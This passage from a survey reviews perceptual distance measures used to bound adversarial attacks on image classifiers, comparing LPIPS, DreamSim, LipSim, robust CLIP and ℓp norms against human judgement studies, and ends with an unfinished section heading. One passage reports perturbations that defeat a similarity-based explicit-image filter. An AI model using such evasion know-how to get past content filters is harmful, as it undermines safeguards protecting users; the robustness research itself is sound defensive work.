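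The researchers scored each of a measure's choices by the share of people who agreed with it. If four out of five people preferred one version, a measure that chose it scored 80%. The table gives each measure's average score over six sets of test patches, before any weights were fitted.

| Measure | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 63.1% |
| VGG responses | 67.0% |
| SqueezeNet responses | 68.6% |
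| AlexNet responses | 68.9% |
| Another person | 73.9% |

The networks closed about half of the gap between ℓ2 and a typical person. A measure could score higher than a typical person by always siding with the majority, because individuals sometimes side with the minority. Fitting the weights added only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points on the output of real image-processing programs, so most of the agreement came from what the networks had already learned. Networks with random weights did little better than ℓ2.

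When Zhang and colleagues used the human judgements to adjust the whole network, it did better on the kinds of distortion it had trained on but worse on those produced by real programs. They also found that networks with better features for recognising objects tended to match people better, but that pattern may not continue. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later experiments in which more accurate classifiers could give worse perceptual distances.

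These tests show which of two distorted patches people find closer to the original, but not at what distance a change becomes visible. Zhang and colleagues also asked people whether pairs of patches were the same or different, and the measures that did well on forced choices tended to do well on this test too. But it only checked whether a measure ranked the pairs correctly, not whether one threshold would work for all of them.

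### Replacing the ℓp ball with an LPIPS ball

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS to set such a threshold. Ideally, their attacker could make any change that people cannot see. Since no formula gives that set, they replaced it with the *neural perceptual threat model*, which allows any picture x̃ that satisfies

‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖₂ ≤ ε,

where φ lists a network's normalised responses from all the layers, scaled by layer size. They left out the weights fitted to human choices. They accepted that the true threshold of visibility may differ between pictures, but used one ε for a whole test set.

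This ball is harder to search than an ℓp ball, because a small change to the pixels can cause a large change in φ. One of the two attacks, perceptual projected gradient descent, approximates the network near the current picture by a table J, which records how much each response changes with each pixel value. It then looks for the step δ that most increases the classifier's error while keeping ‖Jδ‖₂ below a set size. Finding δ and projecting back into the ball both need further approximations.

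The other attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack, replaces the limit with a penalty during the search. It maximises

error(x̃) − λ × max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖₂ − ε),

so the penalty is zero inside the ball and grows outside it. The attack adjusts λ until it finds a misclassified picture within the bound. For perceptual adversarial training, the researchers used a faster version that doesn't search for the best λ and can sometimes leave the ball.

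One study tested whether LPIPS tracks how visible an attack is to people. Online participants saw about 2,800 pairs of pictures, each with an original and an attacked version, and gave 14,000 answers about whether the two were the same. Each picture appeared for one second, with a quarter-second gap between them. Participants called only 4.1% of identical pairs different. The study covered seven kinds of attack, two of them perceptual, at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance of an attack, computed with AlexNet, correlated strongly with the share of its pictures that people called different (r = 0.94).

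That is good evidence that LPIPS can compare one kind of attack with another, which ℓ2 did much less well. However, the correlation is between averages, so it doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice the change in a particular picture. This matters because the same ε has to work for every picture.

The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. "All five" is the share of pictures that a classifier still got right under every one of five attacks. The attacks were ℓ∞, ℓ2, JPEG-based changes, spatial distortion and recolouring, and perceptual training used none of them.

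| Training | Untouched | All five | ℓ2 | Spatial distortion | Recolouring | Lagrangian perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 0.5% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 32.5% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 2.4% |

Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the improvement to LPIPS giving similar distances to attacks that are about equally visible. An LPIPS ball of moderate size can therefore cover all five attacks, whereas an ℓp ball would have to be very large to cover them.

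On CIFAR-10, the best perceptually trained network kept 27.8% accuracy against four attacks together. A network trained directly on all four, using the most damaging one each time, kept 21.4% and took about four times as long to train. However, the perceptually trained network was less accurate on untouched images, at 71.6% compared with 84.0% for the network trained on all four attacks. It also did worse on the standard ℓ∞ test at 8/255, with 28.7% compared with 49.0% for a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks. Perceptual training therefore protects against a wider range of attacks but gives less protection against ℓ∞ attacks, and the strongest perceptual attack still defeats it.

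### The measure can be attacked too

LPIPS depends on a neural network, and small changes to an image can fool neural networks. An attacker can therefore make LPIPS large for pictures that look alike or small for pictures that look different, which are the same two ways that ℓp distances fail.

Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) showed in *R-LPIPS* that small changes to an image can produce a large LPIPS distance. They changed each pixel value by at most 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 levels, in whatever way most altered the network's responses. Nearly every ImageNet-100 picture then had an LPIPS distance from its original above 0.5, which they treated as the threshold for a visible change. They describe the changes as nearly imperceptible, but some may have been visible, since most participants in Redgrave and Czajka's study noticed changes of only 8 levels in bird photographs.

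*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learned distance can also be far too small between images that look very different. CLIP is a network that learned to match pictures with captions, and the angle between its output vectors for two pictures can serve as a distance. The researchers started from a plain grey image and adjusted it until CLIP's output was as close as possible to its output for a photograph. The resulting image looked like noise, so an attacker who had to stay close to the photograph under this distance could submit something that looks nothing like it.

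R-LPIPS tries to reduce these errors by refitting the LPIPS weights on attacked patches. Without an attack, its agreement with people averaged 69.2% over the six sets of patches, almost the same as the 69.8% for LPIPS. When an attacker could alter one of the two distorted patches by up to 8/255, R-LPIPS scored 62.4% and LPIPS 59.9%. The gain is small, and a later test suggests that the attack was weak. Croce and colleagues altered the reference picture instead, by at most 4/255, and reversed most of the metric's choices: R-LPIPS matched human choices only 7.0% of the time on the same collection of patches.

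Ghazanfari and colleagues also used R-LPIPS to attack the perceptually trained CIFAR-10 classifiers from Laidlaw's group. Under the Lagrangian attack, the best classifier kept 9.8% accuracy with an LPIPS limit of 0.5, but only 0.2% with an R-LPIPS limit of 0.5. Robustness in one learned ball therefore doesn't carry over to another. The result doesn't show that R-LPIPS gives the better ball, because R-LPIPS tends to give smaller distances to attacked pictures and the same limit may therefore allow larger changes.

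### DreamSim and a provable alternative

LPIPS compares patches position by position, so it mainly captures texture and fine detail. DreamSim, which Stephanie Fu and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares whole pictures. It runs each picture through CLIP, OpenCLIP (another version of CLIP) and DINO (a network that learned from pictures without labels), then joins the three outputs into one list of numbers. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two pictures' lists.

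DreamSim was tuned on NIGHTS, a set of computer-generated pictures that vary in pose, perspective, colour, shape and number of objects. The pictures come in groups of three, and people chose which of two pictures in each group was more like the third. *DiffSim* (2024) reports 20,019 groups and tests its own similarity measure, taken from an image generator, on 2,120 of them. DreamSim agrees with people's choices 96.2% of the time on NIGHTS and 73.1% of the time on the patches used to develop LPIPS, so the high figure partly reflects an easier test.

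*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) showed that DreamSim is fragile. Changing the reference picture by an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 cut DreamSim's agreement with people on NIGHTS to 46.3%, and a distance of 2 cut it to 0.9%. Spread evenly over a 224×224 colour picture, an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 changes each pixel's red, green and blue values by only a third of one brightness level.

LipSim replaces DreamSim's networks with one that is *1-Lipschitz*: changing the picture by an ℓ2 distance of r can move the network's output by at most r. If every output also has length 1, then

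|d(x + δ, y) − d(x, y)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂,

so a small ℓ2 change to one picture can't greatly alter its distance from another. The network learned by imitating DreamSim on ImageNet pictures and then trained on NIGHTS.

The same property gives a guarantee for each choice of which of two candidate pictures is closer to a reference. Suppose LipSim puts the reference at distance 0.3 from one candidate and 0.5 from the other, and the network's outputs for the two candidates are 0.5 apart. Then changing the reference by less than (0.5 − 0.3)/0.5 = 0.4 in ℓ2 norm cannot reverse the choice.

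One version of LipSim agreed with people 82.9% of the time on untouched pictures. Its answers were both correct and guaranteed for 66.4% of the groups within an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, and for 23.5% within 0.42. The guarantee comes with a loss of more than 13 percentage points of agreement on untouched pictures compared with DreamSim, and it covers radii far below the ℓ2 budget of 3 common on ImageNet.

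The bound also limits only how fast the distance can change, so a useless measure that gave every pair of pictures a distance of zero would satisfy it. LipSim avoids this because it learned from DreamSim and from people's choices, but no proof covers what it learned from them. The guarantee is stated in ℓ2, so it depends on the kind of distance that perceptual measures were meant to replace.

### Distances from robust networks

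Adversarial training can also produce a perceptual distance without using any human judgements of similarity. Croce and colleagues started from CLIP and retrained its image network to minimise

max ‖φ_original(x) − φ(x + δ)‖₂², over changes δ of at most 4/255 under ℓ∞.

The new network's response to an attacked picture should therefore stay close to the original network's response to the untouched picture. The table shows how often the resulting distance agreed with people's choices on NIGHTS, before and after an attack of up to 4/255 on the reference picture.

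| Measure | Untouched | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% |
| LipSim (most robust version) | 85.1% | 32.8% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 90.6% | 74.3% |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% |

Robust training brought the networks' similarity judgments closer to people's. Croce and colleagues suggest that it suppresses responses to faint patterns that mean nothing to people. The improvement also appeared with DINO and with different network designs. However, the robust networks classified untouched pictures less accurately than ordinary CLIP, as usually happens with robust training.

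Robust CLIP was much weaker on the LPIPS patches. Even after tuning on NIGHTS, its accuracy under attack was only 30.2%. The patches differ in fine detail, and an attack of 4/255 may hide those differences.

The researchers also tested the distance in a filter for sexually explicit pictures. The filter compares each new picture with 1,500 labelled ones and copies the label of the most similar. An attacker altered explicit pictures by up to 8/255 to make them resemble safe ones. The filter's catch rate fell from 95.6% to 5.4% with DreamSim, but only from 92.2% to 75.0% with robust CLIP. This test is useful for robustness research because the attacker wants the measure to give a small distance to pictures that look different. Tuning robust CLIP on NIGHTS raised its catch rate under attack to 78.8% but lowered its rate on unaltered pictures to 85.0%, so a measure can overfit to one set of human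 choices.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, also build a distance from robust features. They want to explain a classifier's decision by showing how a picture would have to change for the answer to change. An ordinary distance often leads such a search to an adversarial example, which explains little. They therefore give a tiny change δ the squared length

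Σ_k (1/N_k) ‖J_k δ‖₂²,

where J_k describes how layer k of a robust network responds to each pixel, and N_k is the number of responses in that layer. The distance between two pictures is the length of the shortest path between them, and every picture along the path has to come from an image generator. A direct comparison looks only at the two ends, but this method also penalises a path that passes through brittle changes on the way. Zaher and colleagues report better explanations than earlier methods on three sets of images. The method needs a generator suited to the pictures and a long optimisation for each path, which would make it slow to use inside an attack.

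A distance can also be learned without a classifier. *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (2025) derives its distance from a network trained to remove noise from ImageNet pictures, and tests it on the same patches as LPIPS. This training requires no class labels, so the distance doesn't depend on which categories a classifier's designers chose.

### Is it circular to use one network to test another?

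In one version of perceptual adversarial training, the classifier also supplies the LPIPS distance, so the ball of allowed image changes shifts as the classifier learns. Responding more strongly to a harmful change would push that change outside the ball. The classifier could therefore reduce its training error without learning to withstand the change. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by measuring LPIPS with a separate, fixed AlexNet.

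Using a separate network to measure distance isn't enough if that network shares the classifier's weaknesses. Some faint patterns strongly affect many networks but not people. If the measure is sensitive to these patterns, it gives them a large distance that puts them outside the ball, so the test omits some of the changes most likely to fool the classifier. The collapse of perceptually trained classifiers under R-LPIPS attacks fits this explanation, although the different scales of the two measures could also explain it. If neither the measure nor the classifier responds to a change that alters the label for people, the test misses an invariance adversarial example.

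Robust features respond less to meaningless faint patterns, but their training relies on the ℓp ball again. Robust CLIP's training assumes that all changes within 4/255 are unimportant, so any error in that assumption carries over to the new distance. Reznik and colleagues' experiment showed that robustness within the ball does not ensure human-like judgements outside it.

Human judgements can avoid this circularity, but only if people judge the kind of images that attacks produce. Agreement with people on blurred or compressed patches is weak evidence of agreement on the unusual images that an attack finds by searching the ball. Laidlaw and colleagues showed people images from attacks within their own LPIPS ball, which makes their evidence stronger than forced-choice scores alone. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe the images from their R-LPIPS attacks as invisibly altered, but they did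 not test this with human participants.

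## Which measure best matches human judgements?

No measure has matched human judgements best in every comparison. In a study of just-noticeable changes, the ℓ3 distance, which attacks rarely use, varied least. A quality index called MAD agreed best with ratings of attacked photographs, and DreamSim is best at predicting which of two generated pictures people find closer to a third. These studies gave people different tasks, and none tested Wasserstein distance between pixel positions or mutual information between pixel values, although two included VIF.

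### Do just-noticeable changes lie at the same distance?

If a distance matched perception, each photograph would have a threshold r such that people miss every change smaller than r and notice every larger one. All the just-noticeably different versions of the photograph would then lie at distance r from it. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* by checking whether different just-noticeable versions of one photograph are equally far from it. This test doesn't require knowing r, which may vary between photographs.

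The researchers used three 299×299-pixel ImageNet photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and changed each in ten directions. For the eight artificial directions, they chose a set of colour values and changed each value by the same amount a, increasing those below 128 and decreasing the rest. Each set contained one, 288, 30,603 or all 268,203 values. The smaller sets were in a central block, scattered at random or around the animal's eyes, and some included only red values. The other two directions came from attacks on the Inception V3 classifier.

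Participants used the arrow keys to strengthen or weaken a change one step at a time, and submitted the picture when they first noticed a difference. They could go back to the original at any time, and could give up if an artificial change was still invisible at a = 128. Four of the 34 trials were attention checks, in which heavy noise suddenly appeared at step 20. The researchers recruited 68 people and kept the 42 who stopped within two steps of step 20 in all four.

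### One comparison that rules out every p

When s values in an image each change by the same amount a, the ℓp distance from the original is a × s^(1/p). For any p, two altered images with the same number of changed values are therefore equally far from the original only if a is also the same.

On the cat photograph, changes to 288 red values scattered at random became noticeable at a median a of 62, compared with 37 for the same number of red values around the eyes. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p-value about 0.00001). In every Lp distance with p above zero, the just-noticeable scattered change is therefore about 1.7 times as far from the original as the just-noticeable change to the eyes.

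The formula doesn't cover ℓ0, but the same trials rule it out. The ℓ0 distance stays at 288 however strong the change is, so it can't explain why a change becomes visible as it gets stronger.

Two results for the panda point the same way:

- Changing 288 red values, each in a different pixel, became noticeable at a median of 57.5. Changing all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, which is also 288 values, became noticeable at 31.
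- Changing a central block of 101×101 pixels became noticeable at 6, but changing the whole picture only at 9.5. No ℓp distance allows this, because changing more values by the same amount never makes the distance smaller. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the block stood out against the black and white fur.

### Earth mover's distance, SSIM and a deep network

Sen and colleagues applied the equal-distance test to three other kinds of measure, and all of them failed.

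Earth mover's distance failed most clearly on the cat picture. The distance was far larger for a just-noticeable change to the whole picture than for one to a block of 8×12 pixels. The formula used in this test moves quantities along a single line, apparently between pixel values in a histogram, so it ignores where the pixels are. The distance that Wong and colleagues used for attacks does account for position, but it would probably fail this comparison too, because the whole-picture change pushes every value towards mid-grey, which can mean moving brightness a long way.

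SSIM gave significantly different scores to a just-noticeable attack on the panda and a just-noticeable change to the whole picture.

The deep-network measure was the distance between two pictures' responses in the last hidden layer of Inception V3, where each response is a list of 2,048 numbers. On the macaw, the median ℓ2 distance was 1.8 for scattered red values and 13.6 for one of the attacks. The attack's larger distance is unsurprising, because it was designed to disturb Inception V3.

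### Why ℓ3 came closest

Since no measure passed, the researchers looked for the closest. For each measure, they divided each just-noticeable distance by the distance between the original and a black picture, then compared how much the results varied. The results varied least for ℓ3. Surprisingly, it did better than SSIM and the deep network even though it compares pixels one by one.

The panda medians help explain the result. The table compares a just-noticeable change that alters 96 scattered pixels by 31 levels in all three colours with one that alters the 101×101 block by 6 levels.

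| Distance | Scattered pixels | Block | Larger ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8,928 | 183,618 | 20.6 |
| ℓ2 | 526 | 1,050 | 2.0 |
| ℓ3 | 205 | 188 | 1.1 |
| ℓ∞ | 31 | 6 | 5.2 |

People notice a weaker change when it covers more pixels, but the number of pixels matters less than ℓ1 or ℓ2 implies. ℓ∞ has the opposite problem because it doesn't depend on the number at all. ℓ3 happens to give the number about the right weight for these two changes, but it does much worse on the whole-picture change, which has an ℓ3 distance of about 613 when people first notice it.

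The scoring method also affects the ranking. Dividing each distance by the distance to a black picture favours any measure that gives all slight changes values close to zero, even if some of those values are many times larger than others.

The experiment has other limits. It used only three photographs, and most of the changes were unlike those in real attacks. Participants knew that a change was coming and could check the original, which someone inspecting a suspicious picture often can't do. Nothing in the pictures moved, so the experiment didn't test how well Wasserstein distance handles movement, which is its main strength. Sen and colleagues also didn't test LPIPS or mutual information.

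### Ratings of attacked photographs

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, attacked 12 ImageNet photographs with six methods at five strengths each, producing 360 pictures. In a laboratory, 18 people saw each picture beside its original and rated the change from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). The researchers compared the average ratings with 15 quality measures and three ℓp distances.

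The table shows some of the results. Linear correlation measures how well a fitted curve predicts the ratings, while rank correlation measures only how closely the predicted order of the pictures matches the order of their ratings.

| Measure | Linear correlation | Place out of 18 | Rank correlation | Place out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.977 | 1 | 0.973 | 1 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 2 | 0.958 | 2= |
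| SSIM | 0.936 | 5 | 0.939 | 9 |
| VIF | 0.925 | 6 | 0.932 | 12 |
| ℓ2 | 0.914 | 9 | 0.958 | 2= |
| ℓ0 | 0.885 | 14 | 0.915 | 15 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.517 | 18 | 0.645 | 18 |

MAD (most apparent distortion) uses one method for faint damage and another for obvious damage. This may suit attacked images, which ranged from having no visible damage to being badly damaged.

Fezza and colleagues concluded that ℓp distances are unsuitable and that most of the quality measures are better. The evidence against ℓ∞ is strong, which matters because ℓ∞ is the most common choice in robustness tests. The evidence against ℓ2 is much weaker, because ℓ2 matched the human ranking of the images better than SSIM or VIF did, and tied with PSNR.

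This good result for ℓ2 is compatible with its failure in Sen and colleagues' experiment. The attacks in the rating study ranged from invisible to very annoying, so a measure could score well just by separating weak attacks from strong ones. Sen and colleagues kept visibility constant and varied the kind of change, which is a harder test. It is also closer to how a robustness budget is used, since one value of ε must work for every change an attacker might try.

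### Can LPIPS compare Wasserstein attacks with ℓp attacks?

A Wasserstein budget of 0.005 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 are in different units, so comparing them doesn't show which attack changes an image more visibly. A perceptual distance could provide a common scale. In *Can perceptual similarity metrics be used to compare adversarial attacks?*, Bezirganyan (2023) tested whether LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal responses to two images, could serve as that scale.

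Bezirganyan, then an intern at appliedAI, a German AI organisation, attacked pictures to fool a VGG classifier. As a control, he made "fake adversaries" by adding the change computed for one picture to a different picture. The fakes contain the same sort of noise but rarely fool the classifier, which in one test mislabelled 99% of the attacked pictures and only 7.2% of the fakes. If LPIPS responds only to what people can see, it should give both groups similar scores.

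For an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.05, the result depended on which network LPIPS used. With VGG, the attacked pictures tended to score higher than the fakes, and the two sets of scores were 0.181 apart. With AlexNet, they were only 0.005 apart, so LPIPS seemed usable as long as it didn't share the classifier's network.

This solution didn't work for Wasserstein attacks. Bezirganyan used the improved attacks from Wu's and Hu's groups, at budgets that fooled VGG about as often as the ℓ∞ attack did. The scores of attacked and fake pictures differed clearly with AlexNet and SqueezeNet as well. LPIPS therefore seemed to add something to the scores of Wasserstein attacks that it didn't add to those of ℓ∞ attacks, which would make comparing the two unfair. Bezirganyan concluded that surveys of people are still necessary.

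The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because no participants judged the pictures. The control assumes that a change is about as visible on another picture as on the one it was made for, and Bezirganyan accepts that this may not hold. This assumption is especially doubtful for Wasserstein attacks, which move brightness around within a particular picture and may look out of place on another. The Wasserstein-attacked pictures also fell into two groups. Bezirganyan found by inspection that those with low LPIPS scores were almost indistinguishable from their originals and those with high scores had very noticeable changes, so LPIPS at least partly reflected how visible the changes were.

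### Small rotations and shifts

Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, tested the movements that Sen and colleagues left out. They first measured how far a natural photograph must rotate or shift before people notice, then calculated the smallest movement that would count as noticeable under each of six measures. To put the measures on one scale, they matched each to a database of human ratings and found the point on that scale where people start to see a difference.

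People first noticed a rotation at about 3.6°. On ImageNet photographs, every measure reached its threshold far earlier on average:

- LPIPS and SSIM at 0.15°
- root mean squared error, which ranks changes as ℓ2 does, at 0.19°
- DISTS, which combines network responses with an SSIM-style comparison, at 0.11°

A robustness test that used LPIPS with a threshold for visible change would therefore exclude rotations more than twenty times smaller than the smallest people can see. For shifts, DISTS and one other learned measure came close to the human threshold, though with wide margins of error. No measure matched people on all the movements and lighting changes in the study.

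The exact figures warrant caution because LPIPS reached its threshold at 1.4° on CIFAR-10 pictures, about nine times its ImageNet figure, and the conversion to a common scale relies on ratings of quite different distortions. Few databases cover movement. *RAID-Database* (Daudén-Oliver, Agost-Beltran and colleagues, 2024) begins to fill this gap with human responses to 864 rotated, shifted, resized or noisy pictures.

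### Attacks without a pixel budget

Unrestricted attacks drop the ℓp limit and make changes meant to look natural, such as recolouring a wall. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these attacks on 346 people. Each participant saw 50 real and 50 attacked ImageNet pictures, one at a time and without the originals, and rated each from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

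The researchers counted an attack as imperceptible if its pictures scored within 0.2 points of real ones on average. They used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that two averages are close, because failing to find a difference could mean that the study was too small. None of the six attacks passed this test. The last column shows the highest rank correlation between any of 15 quality measures and the ratings of individual pictures.

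| Attack | Method | Real pictures | Attacked pictures | Best correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Shifts all colours | 0.92 | −1.06 | 0.46 (TOPIQ) |
| cAdv | Recolours regions | 0.92 | −1.67 | 0.17 (PieAPP) |
| NCF | Recolours regions | 1.03 | −1.69 | 0.15 (PSNR) |
| DiffAttack | Image generator | 1.00 | −1.39 | 0.27 (TOPIQ) |
| AdvPP | Image generator | 0.59 | −0.52 | 0.10 (TOPIQ) |
| ACA | Image generator | 0.72 | −1.16 | 0.14 (TOPIQ) |

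TOPIQ, a learned quality measure, matched human judgements most consistently, but its correlation with them was close to zero for the cAdv attack. Of the 15 measures, VIF was the worst for cAdv and SSIM was the worst for SemAdv. LPIPS wasn't the best for any attack. Measures that compare whole collections of pictures did no better. Their combined ranking put NCF first, although people found its pictures the least convincing.

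Part of the weak correlation comes from noisy ratings. The NCF pictures averaged fewer than two ratings each, which limits how well any measure can predict their scores. But the AdvPP pictures averaged about ten, and the best correlation for them was still only 0.10.

A larger reason for the mismatch is probably that all 15 measures compare a picture with its original, which the participants never saw. A picture can differ greatly from its original without looking suspicious. ACA, for example, produces what is in effect a new picture that only vaguely resembles the original, yet people rated its pictures as more real than those from cAdv, which keeps the scene and changes the colours.

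Fazlija and colleagues also tried the language model GPT-4o as a cheap substitute for human participants. It flagged most pictures from four of the attacks, but it rated AdvPP's pictures 0.50 on average, on the "real" side of the scale, while people rated them −0.52.

### Why the rankings change from study to study

Studies of human judgement may ask people to say whether they notice a change, rate an image's quality or, as in Sharif and colleagues' labelling studies, name the object. Someone may notice a change but find it only slightly annoying and still name the object correctly. A measure that predicts people's answers well in one task may therefore not predict them well in the others.

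*Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (Zhao, Lin and Zhu, 2026) compared many measures on three sets of human choices. In each set, people chose which of two pictures was closer to a reference, or better in quality. BAPPS contains the distorted image patches used to develop LPIPS, PieAPP contains distorted photographs, and NIGHTS contains the generated pictures used to tune DreamSim. The table shows each measure's agreement with people.

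| Measure | BAPPS | PieAPP | NIGHTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 63.3% | 58.4% | 56.9% |
| SSIM | 64.1% | 58.4% | 62.1% |
| LPIPS | 66.2% | 64.0% | 74.5% |
| PieAPP's own measure | 62.9% | 71.7% | 62.9% |
| DISTS | 67.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| DreamSim | 68.3% | 71.9% | 95.7% |

DreamSim leads this group on all three datasets, but by a large margin only on NIGHTS. PieAPP nearly matches it on PieAPP's own dataset but falls below PSNR on BAPPS.

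To find out why, Zhao and colleagues built a model of an observer. It represents each picture as a point in a space of perceived qualities, adds random noise to the point, and selects whichever picture lands closer to the reference. About ten dimensions were enough to predict people's choices for distorted pictures, but NIGHTS needed roughly ten times as many. The model takes its features from a network whose layers imitate successive areas of the visual cortex. Features from the highest area made predictions worse for distortions but much better for NIGHTS. The researchers concluded that people construct a different perceptual space for each task. But the sets also contain different pictures, so the task may not explain the whole difference.

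*UniSlider* (2026) found that DreamSim and a newer measure, TPIPS, agreed best with people's judgements of how strongly an image had been edited, followed by LPIPS and CLIP. *JLD* (2026) proposes another perceptual distance and tests it on trials chosen because existing measures disagree on them. The new distance matched the majority of ten participants on 24 of 28 decisions, while DISTS matched it on 14 of 26, about as often as guessing would. More generally, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* that a network that matches people's perceptual judgements may not match their uncertainty or the parts of a picture they rely on.

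Even among studies of whether people can spot an attack, detection rates differ widely at the same budget of 8/255. Over 80% of participants detected the change in Redgrave and Czajka's survey, which first showed them examples of attacked pictures and then showed each bird photograph untouched and at four attack strengths. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, participants labelled a mixture of clean and attacked pictures and identified only 27.4% of the attacked ones, or 42% when the budget doubled to 16/255. The two studies used different attacks as well as different procedures.

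DiffAttack, which has no pixel budget, shows a similar contrast. Its pictures averaged −1.39 in SCOOTER, well on the "modified" side. But in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight people judged 57% of DiffAttack's pictures to be original, compared with 91.5% of clean pictures. SCOOTER attacked an adversarially trained network, which may have forced DiffAttack to make larger changes. Participants in the smaller study also saw pictures from three cruder attacks, which they judged original less than 20% of the time, and DiffAttack's pictures may have looked better by comparison.

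## Could any single distance work?

Every measure that researchers have compared with human judgements has failed on some kind of change. A better one could still exist, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance that always agrees with people about categories is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Their result applies whether the distance compares pixels, measures how far brightness must move or uses a neural network.

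### A perfect distance is already a classifier

The proof relies on the labelling oracle, their idealised human judge. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with the oracle if, for every image x,

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

whenever x₁ has the same label as x and x₂ has a different one. Any two pictures of dogs must therefore be closer to each other than either is to a picture of anything else.

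If somebody had such a distance, they could classify pictures as follows:

1. Pick one labelled picture from each class. For CIFAR-10, that means ten pictures.
2. Measure the distance from the new picture to each of the ten.
3. Return the label of the nearest one.

If the new picture shows a dog, only one of the ten examples has the same label. Alignment makes that example the nearest, so the classifier labels the picture correctly. The same is true of every recognisable picture, including any an attacker makes. To reject unrecognisable pictures too, the classifier needs an eleventh example and a distance that puts those pictures in a separate class.

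Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can build an aligned distance by setting it to 0 when two pictures get the same label and to 1 when they don't.

A distance that is nearly aligned also gives a good classifier. Suppose the distance wrongly places a random picture closer to one from a different class than to one from its own class 1% of the time. A classifier could compare each picture with one random example from each of ten classes and pick the closest. Nine of those examples are from the wrong class, so the classifier makes mistakes on at most 9% of random pictures on average. But an attacker can search for the rare pictures that the distance ranks wrongly.

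### What the proof leaves open

Alignment is a much stricter requirement than a robustness test needs. It requires a handwritten 3 to be closer to every other 3, however slanted or thick, than to the 5 that Tramèr and colleagues made from it by changing 20 pixels. A test could use a distance that puts a few kinds of harmless change inside the budget and that 5 outside it. The proof doesn't cover this weaker requirement.

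The weaker requirement is still demanding, because the ball must contain no image with a different label. Checking this requires knowing the labels of the images in the ball, which means solving the classification problem, though only for images near the test pictures.

The result also shows that a perfect distance is hard to build, not that it is impossible. People label most photographs easily, and classifiers keep improving. But researchers want a distance to test classifiers, and a perfect one would require the classifier they are trying to build. An imperfect distance can still expose errors. If a slightly altered dog still looks like a dog and the classifier calls it a truck, the classifier is wrong, even if the distance ranks other pictures badly.

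An aligned distance isn't necessarily useful. Under the 0-or-1 distance, a ball of radius ½ around one picture of a dog contains every picture of a dog. The distance is also flat almost everywhere, so it gives an attack no direction to search in. It puts a poodle at distance zero from a wolfhound, although nobody would mistake one for the other.

No single distance can work if it must be aligned with every classification task. Suppose one classifier sorts animals by species and another sorts them by colour. For a picture of a black dog, the species task requires a white dog to be closer than a black cat, but the colour task requires the opposite, so no distance can be aligned with both.

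### Small steps that cross a boundary

Another argument is that having the same label is transitive, while being within a fixed budget ε is not. If image a has the same label as b, and b has the same label as c, then a has the same label as c. But if a is within distance ε of b, and b is within ε of c, a may still be more than ε from c. Therefore no continuous distance (one that changes only slightly when the pixels change slightly) can reproduce the category boundaries for all images with one fixed budget.

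Suppose a single distance did work, so that two images have the same label exactly when they are within ε of each other.

1. Blend a photograph of a dog into a photograph of a lion in many small, equal steps.
2. Every image is at distance zero from itself. Because the distance is continuous, each image in the series is within ε of the next if the steps are small enough.
3. Each image therefore has the same label as the next, and by transitivity the dog has the same label as the lion.

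This contradicts the labels, so no such distance exists. Some of the blended images may be unrecognisable, but the argument still holds if "unrecognisable" counts as a label. With the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, 32 steps are enough to turn any picture into any other of the same size, because each step can change every value by up to 8 levels and no value has to change by more than 255.

The argument shows only that the label changes somewhere along the series. If every test image is far from a boundary, one budget may be safe for all of them. The argument also relies on the oracle having sharp boundaries, but real people would probably disagree about the images in the middle.

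Indistinguishability isn't transitive either. In a long row of squares that runs gradually from black to white, each may look identical to its neighbour. A continuous distance with a fixed threshold therefore has the right form for describing invisible changes, but not for describing categories.

### Do similarity judgements follow the rules of distance?

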